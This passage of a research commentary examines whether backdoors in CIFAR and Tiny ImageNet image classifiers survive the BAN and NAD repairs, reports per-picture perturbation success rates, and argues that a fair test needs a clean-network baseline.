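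−L(f(x+δ), t) + β φ(x+δ)·d

where φ is the network's features and β is a weight. The first term favours changes that make the network answer with the target class. The second favours changes that move the features in the same direction as the trigger did.

The test used CIFAR-10 networks with a Hello Kitty backdoor at λ = 0.2, after one of two repairs, BAN or NAD. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. NAD fine-tunes it to respond most strongly to the same parts of a picture as a clean "teacher" network does.

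| Repair | Original trigger | New changes, fitted to each picture |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| NAD | 7.86% | 79.11% |

A clean network would score about 10% by their way of counting, so the original trigger had stopped working. NAD did much better here than in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, where the blended trigger still succeeded 55.04% of the time. But Abad and colleagues trained the teacher on the complete unpoisoned dataset, and a defender who had that dataset could use the teacher as the classifier instead.

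The high success rates in the last column don't prove that a backdoor survived. Small changes fitted to each picture can also make clean networks give a chosen answer, and the team tested clean networks only with the original triggers, not with the same search. Moving the features along d doesn't prove it either, because d points towards the target class, and a change that exploits ordinary features of that class could move them the same way.

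Some of their other results suggest the backdoor does matter. On Tiny ImageNet, they searched for changes of at most 8 steps per pixel value that would produce the target class, without using d. These changes succeeded 91.50% of the time on a network with a blended backdoor and 34.49% of the time on one with a patch backdoor. The networks had the same design and clean data, so the blended backdoor may have made the target class easier to reach. But on CIFAR-100 the two rates were nearly equal, at 72.90% and 75.19%.

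A better test of a repair would also run the same search, with the same limit on pixel changes, on a clean network of the same design. If the changes succeed about as often on both networks, the search has found no sign of the backdoor. If they succeed far more often on the repaired network, the repair has probably left part of the backdoor in place.

The test should also include the original trigger at higher strengths. The experiment leaves open whether one fixed change can activate the repaired network on many pictures. Its changes require a separate search for each picture and access to the network's internals, but an attacker could reuse a fixed pattern without either. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a pattern to future work.
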